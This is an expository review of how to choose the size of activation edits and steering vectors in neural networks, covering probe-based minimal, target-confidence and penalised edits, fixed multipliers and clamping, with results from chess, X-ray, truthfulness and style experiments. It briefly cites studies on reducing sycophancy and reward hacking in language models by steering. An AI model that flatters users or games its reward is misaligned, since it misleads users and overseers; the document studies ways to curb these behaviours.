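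The quality scores are weaker evidence than they look. They cover only the 160 of 300 cases in which every compared output was valid, so text that an edit had ruined would have been excluded before scoring. The unedited model's text has no quality score, which leaves no baseline for measuring damage. The test also compares two directions under the same sizing rule, so it doesn't show whether 0.9999 was a better target than 0.95 or the boundary itself.

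### Taking the target from observed hidden states

Another approach is to choose a target logit from the range the probe reaches on real examples. This avoids the problem with |w|. If w and b double, the observed logits and the target double too, so the edit size stays the same.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh and colleagues (2020) intervened on networks that compute a logit for each named concept and base the final prediction on those logits alone. One network identified bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. When a user corrected an attribute, the researchers set its logit to the 95th percentile of the training logits if the attribute was present and to the 5th if it was absent.

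They called this choice ad hoc and suspected that it made corrections less effective. To check, they trained a variant whose final step took probabilities instead of logits, so that a correction could insert a 0 or a 1. Corrections worked better, but before any correction the variant misidentified 22.4% of the birds, compared with 19.9% for the original.

Percentiles over the whole training set also work poorly for rare concepts. If only 3% of images have the concept and the network recognises it well, the image at the 95th percentile doesn't have it. Taking the percentile among examples that have the concept would avoid this.

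Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, noticed another fault. If a logit is already above the 95th percentile, setting it to that value moves it in the wrong direction. Leaving the logit unchanged would solve this, but they also wanted to limit the size of the change. In their model, changing one concept's logit shifts the logits of related concepts, so too large a change would override everything the network had inferred from the image.

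Their network therefore predicts the mean and covariance of a normal distribution over the concept logits. A correction moves the logits as far as possible towards the user's values while staying inside a confidence region around the prediction. For a single concept at the 95% level, the logit moves by 1.96 standard deviations in the desired direction.

This caps the move but doesn't ensure that it crosses the boundary. A logit of −8 with a standard deviation of 2 would rise only to −4.08, a probability of 0.017. This isn't a problem in Vandenhirtz and colleagues' model, which inserts the user's value for the corrected concept directly and uses the shifted logit only to update the other concepts. Someone editing an ordinary hidden state can't set the concept's value directly, so the edit could leave the probe's prediction unchanged.

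On bird photographs, both kinds of correction helped, but the confidence region worked better than percentiles, and the exact confidence level made little difference. In a later comparison, *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the confidence region often gave better accuracy on the concepts. But a rival rule that needs no information about how concepts vary together was usually best or nearly best on the final prediction, which is what most users care about.

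*The Assistant Axis* (Lu et al., 2026) returns to percentile targets, this time for language models. It uses a unit vector v whose direction separates a model's default assistant persona from other roles the model can play. The paper computes the projection v·h for many hidden states and takes the 25th percentile as a floor τ. The edit moves each hidden state below the floor by τ − v·h along v and leaves the rest unchanged. The formula contains no probe weights, so |w| can't distort the edit size.

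The percentile still has to be chosen. Lu and colleagues picked the 25th because it gave the best balance between safety and capability, but for a very similar direction in one model, the 1st also seemed effective. A floor also depends on the data used to set it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that floors set on English text do not carry over to other languages. In *ContextEcho* (2026), pushing a drifted model back along this axis restored its typical projection but not its typical behaviour. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) notes that thresholds with a stronger effect also change more of the model's reasoning.

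### A target logit in a chess model

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) contains the most direct test of a target rule against a fixed push. Karvonen trained small language models on the written moves of 16 million chess games, then trained probes to identify the piece on each square from the hidden state. The better model's probes were right for 99.6% of squares.

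For each of 5,000 positions, he found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted that piece's probe direction from the hidden state, leaving the written moves unchanged. If the edit worked, the model would continue as though the piece were gone, so he sampled five moves and counted how many were legal on a board without it. Only about 41% were legal without the edit, mostly because the model kept moving the missing piece. An edit of the same size at every position raised the share to 92% in the larger model and 90% in the smaller.

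Karvonen then varied the size of the shift so that the probe's logit for the piece always ended near a target. He tried several targets and settled on −10. His probes had 13 possible outputs for each square, so the logit of one piece alone doesn't determine its probability. In a probe with two outputs, a logit of −10 would mean a probability of about 0.00005, close to Gao and colleagues' target for removal.

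The target rule worked, but it was consistently 1 to 2 percentage points worse than the fixed size. When Karvonen instead searched a range of sizes for each move and kept one that led to legal moves, the share of legal moves reached about 98%. He had to look at the model's output to choose each size, so the search gives an upper bound but isn't a usable method. The best size evidently differed from move to move, and the probe's logit predicted it poorly.

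## Letting a penalty decide how far to move

In the two-number example, the input at g = −8 needs an edit more than twice as long as the input at g = −2 does to reach a confidence of 0.95. If long edits are risky, a user might accept a lower confidence for an input that starts so far from the boundary. A penalised edit seems to allow this, because it minimises λ times the probe's error plus the distance moved. The hidden state keeps moving only while λ times the fall in the probe's error is greater than the extra distance.

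Laguna and colleagues use this rule to let people correct an ordinary classifier, as the doctor with the missed edema wanted to do. The rule also works for several corrections at once. If two concepts have nearly parallel probe directions, no short edit can raise one and lower the other, so meeting strict targets for both could require a very large edit. A penalty instead gives a compromise between meeting the targets and keeping the edit small.

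### From a correction to a new prediction

In the first of three steps, Laguna and colleagues train a probe at one layer of the finished classifier, using a small set of examples with concept labels. The classifier's own training data needs no concept labels.

Next comes the edit. The user supplies concept values, and the method looks for a hidden state close to the original from which the probe predicts those values. An exact match would take an infinitely long edit, so the method minimises

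λ · (probe's error at h') + |h' − h|

For a single concept, the probe's error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the user's value. A larger λ makes this error count for more and so lengthens the edit. This λ is different from the one in the previous section's ridge penalty, which acts on the probe's weights. An optimiser starts from h and takes small steps until the steps become negligible or it has taken a set number of them.

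In the experiments, uncorrected concepts kept the values the probe originally predicted. If the edit shifts one of them, the probe's error rises, which partly protects those concepts from side effects. Finally, the later layers compute a new prediction from h'.

### The target hidden in λ

Laguna and colleagues find the minimum numerically. With one concept and a linear probe, the minimum also has an exact formula. The derivation below starts from their objective but is not theirs.

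The best direction is again along w. Suppose the concept should be present. After a push of size t the logit is g + t|w|, and the sum to minimise is

λ · ln(1 + e^(−(g + t|w|))) + t

Let p be the probe's probability after the push. Pushing slightly further lowers the first term at the rate λ|w|(1 − p) and raises the second at the rate 1, so going on is worthwhile as long as λ|w|(1 − p) is above 1. This quantity falls as p rises, and the edit stops where

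p = 1 − 1/(λ|w|)

A hidden state that already has this probability or more doesn't move. If λ|w| is 1 or less, nothing moves at all.

With |w| = 2, a λ of 0.8 stops the edit at a probability of 0.375, short of the boundary, so the probe still classifies the concept as absent. A λ of 1 moves the hidden state to the boundary, and a λ of 3.2 raises the probability to 0.844. Reaching a probability of 0.95 requires a λ of 10, and reaching 0.9999 requires a λ of 5,000.

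The starting logit g doesn't appear in the formula, so in this simple case the penalised edit is a target-confidence edit whose target the user never sees. Despite the penalty, it moves the hidden state for the input at g = −8 as far as needed to reach the same confidence as the others, because each unit of distance adds the same penalty however far the hidden state has already moved.

The implied target changes with the length of w, which is useful because the edit size then varies less than it would with a fixed target. The edit size is (ln(λ|w| − 1) − g)/|w|. With λ = 0.8 and the hidden state one unit from the boundary, it is 0.74, 1.20, 1.21 and 1.15 for probes with |w| of 2, 4, 8 and 16. An explicit target of 0.9999 gave sizes from 5.61 down to 1.58 for the same probes. A longer w raises the implied confidence but shortens the distance needed to change the logit by one unit, and these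 effects partly cancel. The overshoot past the boundary never exceeds about 0.28λ, whatever |w| is.

That protects against a probe whose weights have grown very large, but not against one whose weights are small. With |w| = 1, the same λ of 0.8 leaves the hidden state where it is. λ also doesn't carry over between layers, because if hidden states are ten times as long, λ must be ten times as large to imply the same confidence. A long w can also point in an unhelpful direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) finds that probes trained without regularisation favour features that are unfaithful under intervention.

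### Squaring the distance

Many penalties use the squared distance, which is smoother and so easier to optimise. The penalty added by each further step then grows with the distance already moved, and the edit stops where λ|w|(1 − p) = 2t. The table shows both versions for the three inputs from the first section, again with |w| = 2. Each cell gives the edit size, then the probe's probability after the edit.

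| Distance and λ | Input at g = −2 | Input at g = −8 | Input at g = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsquared, 0.8 | 0.74, giving 0.375 | 3.74, giving 0.375 | 0, stays at 0.731 |
| Unsquared, 3.2 | 1.84, giving 0.844 | 4.84, giving 0.844 | 0.34, giving 0.844 |
| Squared, 0.8 | 0.56, giving 0.295 | 0.80, giving 0.002 | 0.17, giving 0.791 |
| Squared, 3.2 | 1.23, giving 0.615 | 2.89, giving 0.098 | 0.43, giving 0.865 |

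Squaring the distance gives the input at g = −8 a shorter edit and a lower final confidence, as a penalty on distance seemed likely to do. Every hidden state moves at least a little, and none moves further than λ|w|/2. Inputs deep on the wrong side all move by nearly this maximum, so the rule treats them much like a fixed-scale shift. However, a single λ no longer guarantees that the probe flips. An input one unit from the boundary needs a λ of 2 to reach it and an input four units away needs 8, while the unsquared version needs a λ of 1 for both.

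The paper specifies the unsquared Euclidean distance, as does Marcinkevičs's doctoral thesis, *Explore, Support, and Interact* (2024), which has a chapter on the same method. Anyone who reuses Laguna and colleagues' code should still check whether `intervene.py` squares the distance, because a λ tuned for one version will not have the same effect in the other.

Marcinkevičs also divides the probe's summed error by the number of concepts, K, so a single corrected concept has a weight of only λ/K. If its direction is perpendicular to those of the other concepts, the edit stops at a probability of 1 − K/(λ|w|), which means a longer list of concepts weakens each correction. With 13 concepts and a λ of 0.8, correcting one of them has no effect unless |w| is above 16.25. Correcting several concepts together works better because one distance penalty covers the combined move. If their directions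 are perpendicular and their starting points are equal, correcting four concepts at once leaves each with half the error that would remain if it were corrected alone.

### What a larger λ did

Laguna and colleagues tried five values of λ, from 0.2 to 3.2, each double the one before. One test used 50,000 synthetic examples in which 30 yes-or-no concepts fully determined a yes-or-no answer. The other used Animals with Attributes 2, which has 37,322 photographs labelled with species and 85 attributes. The researchers supplied the true values of more and more concepts and plotted how well the classifier predicted the answer. Edits helped at every value of λ for the photographs, and a larger λ made them more effective on both datasets.

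This is some evidence for longer edits, but all the corrections were true. Laguna and colleagues point out that moving the probe closer to the truth should help. A large λ would also increase the effect of a doctor's mistakes. The tests stopped at 3.2 without reaching a value at which the edits started to do harm. The main experiments used 0.8, which the researchers describe as an average case and did not tune.

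*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) suggests that a stronger edit is not always better. Its method adds an offset to the score of each concept present in an image, equal to a strength s times the 90th percentile of the positive activations. On ImageNet and a set of bird photographs, a mild strength of 0.5 gave the best balance between correcting wrong predictions and preserving right ones. The method edits named concept scores, not an ordinary hidden state, so this value can't be used to choose λ. The same balance still matters for λ, because the average score can rise even when the edit spoils some individual predictions.

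Laguna and colleagues also checked whether the edited hidden states still resembled real ones by plotting those from the synthetic data along the two directions in which they vary most. At a λ of 0.2, the edited states mostly stayed near the originals. At 0.4, many of them lay visibly outside the original cloud, and the main experiments used 0.8. In the two-number example, neither 0.2 nor 0.4 would have moved the hidden state. They may have done so in the experiment because the real probes had longer weight vectors, the errors of several concepts added up, or the code squared the distance.

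The classifier's predictions improved anyway at 0.8, which is evidence against the main argument for the minimal edit, that later layers can't be relied on to process unfamiliar hidden states correctly. This evidence is limited because the classifier produced only one output, so the edit couldn't damage any others, and because a plot of two directions leaves out most of the ways a hidden state can vary.

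The results depended on how distance was measured. When Laguna and colleagues used cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between h and h', edits helped less on both datasets and made the predictions for the animal photographs slightly worse. But λ then weighs the probe's error against an angle instead of a length, so the edits probably changed in size as well as direction. The comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

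### X-ray classifiers that ignored the edit

To compare classifiers, Laguna and colleagues define *intervenability*, the average amount by which an edit reduces the classifier's prediction error:

average of (error without the edit − error with the edit)

The average runs over inputs and over choices of which concepts to correct. If an edit raises the probability of the right answer from 0.6 to 0.8, the logarithmic error used for the probe falls from 0.51 to 0.22, and this input contributes 0.29. Edits bring no benefit on average if the value is zero, and they do harm if it is negative.

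Low intervenability isn't always a fault. The concepts may have no bearing on the answer, in which case a good classifier should ignore them. Or the hidden state may already encode them so well that the true values add nothing. Laguna and colleagues mention both possibilities. Their definition also implies a third, because it includes the edit, which depends on λ. A classifier can therefore score badly just because the edits were too short.

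The chest X-ray experiments used 54,276 images from a hospital in Boston (the MIMIC-CXR dataset) and 49,408 from Stanford (CheXpert). The classifier had to decide whether an X-ray showed any abnormal finding, and the concepts were 13 labels taken from radiologists' reports. The edits did not help the ordinary classifiers on either dataset, even though an edema or a fracture should be enough to classify an X-ray as abnormal.

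Laguna and colleagues suspect that the classifiers did not rely strongly on the listed findings, which is one of several reasons a network may not respond when the probe's prediction flips. The probe was also far from perfect, with an average AUROC of 0.743 on MIMIC-CXR, meaning that it ranked a random image with a given finding above a random image without it about three times in four. The researchers varied λ only on the synthetic data and the animal photographs, so it is unknown whether longer edits would have worked on the X-rays.

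### Training the network to respond

Laguna and colleagues dealt with the problem by changing the network instead of the edit. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) had already argued for this approach in concept bottleneck models, which base their predictions on named concepts. Training such a network involves no corrections, so nothing rewards the network for responding well to them. The paper therefore included corrections in the training objective.

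To apply *fine-tuning for intervenability* to an ordinary classifier, the researchers compute the hidden states of a batch of labelled examples. They supply the true values for a random half of the concepts and find the penalised edit for each example. The later layers then predict the answer from the edited state, and training adjusts their weights to reduce the error, leaving the earlier layers and the probe unchanged.

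The general method also includes the error on unedited hidden states, with a weight that the user chooses. In the experiments, the researchers set that weight to zero, which simplified the computation. Training on edited states alone could easily have made the classifier worse on unedited inputs. The table shows how well it predicted the answer without any edit, before and after fine-tuning. The Brier score measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true outcomes, and lower is better.

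| Dataset | AUROC before | AUROC after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.686 | 0.695 | 0.460 | 0.285 |
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.199 | 0.195 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.789 | 0.808 | 0.444 | 0.314 |

Performance did not fall on these three datasets, and the X-ray classifier improved. On the synthetic data, the small rise in AUROC was well within the variation between runs, but the probabilities became much better calibrated. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs for which a language model proposed the concepts, AUROC fell slightly, from 0.879 to 0.873. On a dataset of bird photographs, however, the classifier became noticeably worse at identifying birds without corrections. Laguna and colleagues attributed this to a weak association between the concepts and the classifier's hidden states.

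After the researchers fine-tuned the X-ray classifiers, edits improved their predictions. The fine-tuned classifiers also did better with corrections than concept bottleneck models trained for the purpose, while on the synthetic data the two performed about equally. Fine-tuning needed few labels. On the synthetic data, edits still had a substantial effect when the researchers used only 0.5% of the validation set, about 50 examples.

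The X-ray result helps explain the earlier failure. Fine-tuning left the early layers and the probe unchanged, so with the same λ it didn't change the edited hidden states either. The edits must therefore have already carried usable information that the original later layers didn't use. A longer edit might still have affected those layers.

Laguna and colleagues also fine-tuned a classifier to predict the concepts alongside the answer. On the synthetic data, this made the concepts easier to read from the hidden state, raising their average AUROC from 0.716 to 0.784, but it did not make edits as effective as fine-tuning for intervenability did. When the listed concepts accounted for only part of the answer, edits helped this classifier less than they helped the original one.

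Fine-tuning makes unfamiliar hidden states much less of a concern, since the later layers have now been trained on edited ones. It may also make the exact edit rule matter less. Fine-tuning was as effective with cosine distance as with Euclidean distance, even though cosine distance had worked poorly on ordinary classifiers. But the later layers are trained on edits made with a particular λ, so a user who changes λ afterwards is again giving them hidden states they weren't trained on.

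Whether this counts as a solution depends on why someone is editing. A doctor wants a classifier that uses corrections, and the fine-tuned one does. A linguist who wants to know whether a network uses a concept can't fine-tune it first, because the edit would then show what the new weights do, not what the original network does. *Intervening in Black Box* (2025) corrects whole classes that a classifier confuses, instead of single inputs, and reports how accuracy changes on the classes it did not correct. A similar check would be useful here, because an average improvement in prediction error doesn't show which inputs got worse predictions.

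### Penalties without a probe

Some recent methods still restrain the edit but target the model's output directly instead of the probe's error. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) object that a separately trained probe may not match how the model makes its predictions. Their method follows the gradient of the model's own output, raising the probability of the wanted continuation and lowering that of the original one. *iLens* (2026) approximates the effect of an edit on a chosen output token as linear, then uses a regularised version of the shortest edit that would produce the desired change. With both methods, the user still has to choose how much the output should change.

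A distance penalty can have no effect on the edit. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) moves the hidden state towards examples with the desired behaviour and away from examples without it, and its objective penalises distance from the starting point. Here the coefficient multiplies the distance, so a larger value means a shorter edit. But in most of the experiments the coefficient was zero, because the method usually took only one step to save time. A positive value would not have changed a single step, since the penalty's gradient is zero at the starting point. The direction of the step still depends on the input, but its length is a fixed setting.

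## Adding the same amount to every input

The minimal, target-confidence and penalised edits all use a probe to set their size, so an error in the probe becomes an error in the edit. A fixed-scale shift avoids this by adding the same vector to every hidden state. That vector is usually a difference of means, which doesn't require calibrated probabilities.

Researchers choose the multiplier by running the edited model at several strengths, scoring its output and keeping the strength that works best. Scoring the output matters because an edit can flip a probe's prediction without changing the model's answer. In Karvonen's chess models, a single fixed edit size did slightly better than sizes computed from a target logit.

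A constant edit also makes effects easier to compare, because a difference in how two inputs respond can't come from a difference in edit size. Researchers can test a direction against random vectors of the same length to see how much of the effect any edit of that size would have produced.

### An early version for truthful answers

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, an early example, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make LLaMA-7B's answers more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They edited the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens, rather than the whole hidden state. They trained a probe on every head and picked the 48 heads whose probes best separated true answers from false ones. At every token the model generated, they shifted each chosen head's output along that head's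 own direction by α standard deviations, a distance the probes did not determine.

Li and colleagues had no theory for the best α, so they tried a range of values on 81 questions and chose α = 15. Their main score, truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, rose and then fell as α grew. At high values of α, the model more often replied "I have no comment", which is truthful but uninformative. They advise users to set α according to how concerned they are about false answers.

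They also tuned α separately for each of several directions. The unedited model scored 30.5%. A random direction reached only 31.2% at its best α of 20, so a large push alone raised the score very little. The probe's direction reached 34.8% at an α of 15, and the difference-of-means direction reached 42.3% at an α of 20.

Accuracy also rose on three other question sets with the settings from TruthfulQA unchanged: from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. So a fixed multiplier can work on new questions, at least within one model and for a similar kind of task.

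Because the shift is the same for every input, a developer can add it to the network's bias terms, the constants that a layer already adds to its output. The edited model then runs at its original speed. An edit that depends on the current hidden state can't be stored this way.

### What the multiplier measures

A multiplier of 15 means little without its unit. Many researchers use the length of the raw difference-of-means vector as the unit. Li and colleagues used the standard deviation of the values along the direction. Others divide the size of the edit by the typical length of a hidden state at that layer. The hypothetical example below converts a raw multiplier of 3 into the other two units at two layers.

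| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the difference-of-means vector | 5 | 8 |
| Standard deviation along it | 2.5 | 8 |
| Typical length of a hidden state | 50 | 200 |
| Edit size at a raw multiplier of 3 | 15 | 24 |
| The same edit in standard deviations | 6 | 3 |
| The same edit as a fraction of typical length | 0.3 | 0.12 |

The edit is longer at layer B but smaller by both relative measures. The multiplier at layer B would have to be 6 to match layer A's 6 standard deviations, and 7.5 to match its fraction of 0.3. The two measures give different multipliers because hidden states can be long without varying much along the chosen direction. The fraction is a natural choice for language models, because most rescale each hidden state to a standard length before a layer processes it.

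Some researchers first scale the vector to length 1, which makes the multiplier equal to the edit size. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, did this to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion. They tried multipliers up to 5,000 in Gemma 2 27B but only 500 in Qwen 3 32B, because Qwen's hidden states were much shorter at the layer they edited. For their main comparison, they used 2,000 for Gemma and 200 for Qwen. When they added a random vector to Qwen with a multiplier of 2,000, the model produced repetitive non-answers.

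Raw multiples partly adjust for this, since the difference between two averages tends to be longer where the hidden states are longer, but the length of that difference also varies for other reasons. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made vectors for 36 writing styles, such as formal tone or rhyme. To combine several styles, they scaled each vector to length 1 and set the shared multiplier to twice the average length of the original vectors. The shared multiplier was 30 at layer 16 and 58 at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B, but 4 and 8 in Llama-3.1-8B. A raw multiplier of 2 therefore pushed Qwen's hidden states about seven times as far as Llama's on average, and nearly twice as far at layer 20 as at layer 16.

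The number of examples used to build the vector also matters. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) reports that vectors built from few examples worked best at low multipliers, while those built from more examples kept improving at higher ones. Bas and Novak attribute this to the greater stability of larger samples. Part of the explanation may be that the multiplier scales the raw difference, which shrank as they added examples, and a shorter vector needs a larger multiplier to move the hidden state equally far.

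### Finding the multiplier

A search that scores only the concept will tend to pick a strength that ruins the text. To prevent this, Subbiah and colleagues required a minimum coherence score, which a language model graded from 0 to 100. They tried whole-number multipliers from 1 to 5 at two layers and kept the setting that expressed the style most strongly among those with an average coherence of at least 75. Then they searched within 0.5 of that multiplier in steps of 0.1. The search stopped early if a setting scored at least 90 for style and met the coherence minimum. Other researchers often use a minimum of 50.

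For some styles, this search found no good setting. When steering failed, Qwen's outputs were more often incoherent, while Llama's more often didn't show the style. Some of the incoherence may come from testing each setting on only five questions, since a bad setting could score above the floor by chance. The chosen settings also often worked much less well when the models wrote summaries and emails instead of answering short questions.

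*AxBench* uses a different safeguard, the harmonic mean of three grades for how well the output expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the instruction. For each concept, it tries 14 multipliers, each applied to the highest value recorded along the direction. It chooses the multiplier on half of the instructions and reports the score on the other half, because a setting usually scores better on the instructions used to choose it than on new ones.

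Kelkar and colleagues also separated tuning from testing, using 300 philosophical questions on which the user states an opinion. They randomly split the questions in half several times, choosing each multiplier on one half and testing it on the other. The separation wasn't complete, because 18 to 22 of the 150 questions in each test set had appeared in the tuning half of another split.

The most useful check was to add ten random vectors at the same multiplier. In Gemma, these barely changed the model's preference for the sycophantic answer. Vectors for critical roles such as "Skeptic" and "Judge" reduced it more than the random average did, by 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations of the random vectors' effects. In Qwen, the random vectors themselves reduced sycophancy on average, and the role vectors exceeded that average reduction by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations. Some of the apparent success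 in Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the network, regardless of direction. Without this control, Qwen would have looked like the better result, because its role vectors achieved 98% of the effect of a vector built specifically for sycophancy, compared with 68% in Gemma.

The selection rule picked the multiplier whose effect differed most from that of the random vectors, even if the text no longer made sense. For a "Pacifist" vector in Qwen, this multiplier was 500, at which the model repeated "the truth that is the truth" in a loop.

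*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026) tested an edit that makes a small Llama model's prose calmer or stormier, for an art installation in which the model continues a Joseph Conrad novella. The search covered all 28 layers, with eight strengths at each, from 0.05 to 0.5 of the layer's average hidden-state length, and produced 4,480 passages. A probe scored how stormy each passage was. Because the probe could score broken text as extremely stormy, a language model also rated coherence from 1 to 5.

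The edit had the most control in the middle layers at moderate to high strengths, but it also reduced coherence there. Conrad's own passages averaged 4.91 for coherence, while the eight settings that Wei and colleagues kept averaged 3.5. They required only an average above 2.5, which may be enough for a gallery artwork but would be too low for most chatbots. It was also easier to make calm prose stormy than to make stormy prose calm, so a strength that works in one direction may be too weak in the other.

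Other results suggest a similar scale. In Llama-3.1-8B, a hidden state's typical length is roughly equal to its layer number, so the vectors Subbiah and colleagues used, of length 4 at layer 16 and 8 at layer 20, were about 0.25 and 0.4 of the typical length. An edit that made the same model talk about the Eiffel Tower worked only within a narrow range, and best at about half the typical length. These fractions are reasonable starting points for a search, but they come from different kinds of vectors and can't replace tuning.

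### Searching on a budget

Testing every combination of layer and multiplier takes a lot of compute. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, so nine multipliers make 720 settings, and each one requires generating and grading many answers. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 50 trials per concept, for 20 concepts in three models, with raw multipliers from 0.5 to 4.5. A search algorithm chose each new setting based on the results so far.

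The search took fewer trials when it was limited to the 15 layers where the differences between positive and negative examples agreed most closely in direction. The average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score fell from 13.7 to 8.2. The final score barely changed overall, but it fell noticeably for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by as much as 10.8 points.

Some concepts worked across many layers and multipliers, while others worked only within a narrow range, and a small change in either setting sharply lowered the score. A good direction could therefore look useless when tested with a multiplier chosen for another concept.

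Their score is the ordinary average of a concept grade and a coherence grade, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept can still get 50 out of 100, whereas the harmonic mean in *AxBench* would give it zero. They also used the same 100 questions to choose settings and to report the best score, so that score is probably somewhat too high.

Computing the multiplier from the examples would take even less work. Bas and Novak checked whether a larger gap between positive and negative examples predicted better steering across 50 behaviours. The correlation was −0.045, indistinguishable from zero, and they conclude that such statistics can't be used to choose the multiplier in advance. But they compared the gap with how strongly the trait appeared, not with the best multiplier for each behaviour, so their result is only indirect evidence for that conclusion.

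### Adding a constant or clamping to one

Clamping and a fixed-scale shift both use a single number for all inputs. A shift adds that number to the hidden state's coordinate along the direction, while clamping sets the coordinate to that number. The inputs in the two-number example have coordinates of −1, −4 and 0.5 along w. Adding 3 changes these to 2, −1 and 3.5. Clamping to 2 moves the inputs by 3, 6 and 1.5, so all three end at 2, where the probe's probability is 0.982. Clamping is therefore a target rule, but it also pulls back inputs that are already past the target.

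*AxBench* compares adding and clamping on 500 concepts in each of four settings (two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models), using directions from sparse autoencoders. On average, adding scored 0.165 out of 2 and clamping scored 0.088, so both methods mostly failed. The gap was smaller in the larger model, and at that model's later layer, clamping did better than adding on about half of the concepts.

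Clamping did better than adding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an autoencoder feature for the Eiffel Tower. The experiment imitated Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic clamped a feature to make its model keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. At the multiplier that worked best for adding, clamping made the model refer to the tower more, without making the text less fluent or less responsive to the instruction. This may be because clamping overcomes other features that suppress the concept. Clamping also prevents the feature from building up when the model has already mentioned the tower and the feature is active before the edit.

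The *AxBench* result covers far more concepts, but it may reflect the features as much as the clamping. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that autoencoder directions steered much better on the same benchmark when they selected and labelled the features with a supervised method. They argue that the original comparison underrated these directions.

The size of the gap is also puzzling, because an autoencoder feature is zero on most tokens, where adding a value and clamping to that value are the same edit. However, the formula in *AxBench* uses the feature's value before the step that sets weak activations to zero. If the code did the same, clamping changed the edit size at nearly every token, including those where the feature was inactive. This could also help explain why small clamping values affected the text much as large ones did.

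## Does crossing the probe's boundary change the model's answer?

The case for the minimal edit holds only if a small step across the boundary changes what the model does, while the case for a target confidence holds only if the model needs a longer step. The probe can't show whether either condition is met, because researchers fit it to labels rather than to the model's answers. The later layers may change the answer at a different point along the probe's direction, use a different direction, or not use the concept at all.

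### The same direction with a different threshold

The size of the edit can greatly affect how many answers flip, even when inputs differ only in their thresholds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every input starts far on the wrong side of the boundary and that the model's answer flips once the probe's logit passes a threshold. The thresholds are normally distributed across inputs, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5. The minimal edit raises every logit to zero, which flips the answer for half of the inputs. An edit with a target probability of 0.95 raises the logit to 2.94, almost two standard deviations above the mean, and flips the answer for about 97.5% of them.

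Other assumptions lead to very different flip rates.

| The model's thresholds | Minimal edit | Target of 0.95 | Target of 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 0, standard deviation 1.5 | 50% | 97.5% | over 99.9% |
| Centre 2, standard deviation 1.5 | 9% | 74% | over 99.9% |
| Centre −2, standard deviation 1.5 | 91% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Centre 0, standard deviation 5 | 50% | 72% | 97% |
| As in the first row, but 30% of inputs ignore the direction | 35% | 68% | 70% |
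| All inputs ignore the direction | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the model's answer changes before the hidden state reaches the probe's boundary, as in the third row, the minimal edit already flips the answer for most inputs. In the last two rows, moving the hidden state farther can't raise the flip rate above the share of inputs that respond to the direction.

The thresholds are in logit units, so doubling w and b also doubles the thresholds and raises the standard deviation in the first row to 3. The same target of 0.95 then flips the model's answer on only 84% of the inputs.

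One can find the real thresholds by moving each input's hidden state along w in small steps and recording the probe's logit at which the model's answer changes. These thresholds can vary widely between inputs, judging by how much the best edit size varied between moves in Karvonen's chess models.

### A different direction

Now suppose that the later layers respond to a direction u, and that the answer flips once the hidden state has moved a distance D along it. If θ is the angle between w and u, a push of size t along w moves the hidden state only t·cos θ along u. The flip therefore requires

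t = D / cos θ

If the cosine is 0.9, the push along w must be 11% longer than a push along u, and if it is 0.1, the push must be ten times as long. In the two-number example, where the answer depended only on the first number, the cosine was 0.6, so flipping the answer took an edit of 1.67 instead of 1. If the cosine is zero, no push along w works, and if it is negative, every push moves the model away from the wanted answer.

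This formula treats the later layers as linear. In a real network they are nonlinear, so u differs between inputs and changes as the hidden state moves. Moving along a probe's direction can therefore affect the model's answer strongly on one input and hardly at all on another.

### Scoring an edit with a second probe

Gao and colleagues' edits had a perfect success rate on the probe, which shows why the probe that sets the edit size can't also be used to evaluate the result. Canby and colleagues evaluated edits with separate *validation probes*, and their definitions affect how different edit sizes score.

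For an edit meant to make a singular subject plural, completeness is the probability that the validation probe assigns to "plural" after the edit. Selectivity is lower the more the edit shifts that probability for the nearby noun. If the noun's probability of being plural falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the shift is 0.2. The largest possible shift from 0.8 is 0.8, so the edit has caused a quarter of the maximum shift, and selectivity is 0.75. If completeness is 0.9, *reliability*, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.82.

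The minimal edit can't score well on this measure, regardless of its effect on the model. If the validation probe had the same boundary as the editing probe, completeness would be 0.5, and reliability would be at most 0.67 even with no side effects. The measure gives higher scores to edits that make the validation probe confident, even when a smaller edit would change the model's answer.

A second probe also helps reveal a fault in the first. In the Wikipedia sentences that Canby and colleagues used, a plural noun just before the verb was roughly twice as common after a plural subject as after a singular one. A probe can therefore rely partly on the nearby noun to predict the subject's number, and pushing along its direction then changes the number of both. Canby and colleagues removed this correlation from the data for the validation probes but left it in the data for the editing probes,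 because people who edit models can't always remove such correlations. The validation probes were 99.4% accurate on the subject's number and 88.4% accurate on the nearby noun's.

### Just past the boundary in BERT

Canby and colleagues compared six methods, and two of them come close to a test of stopping at the boundary against going past it.

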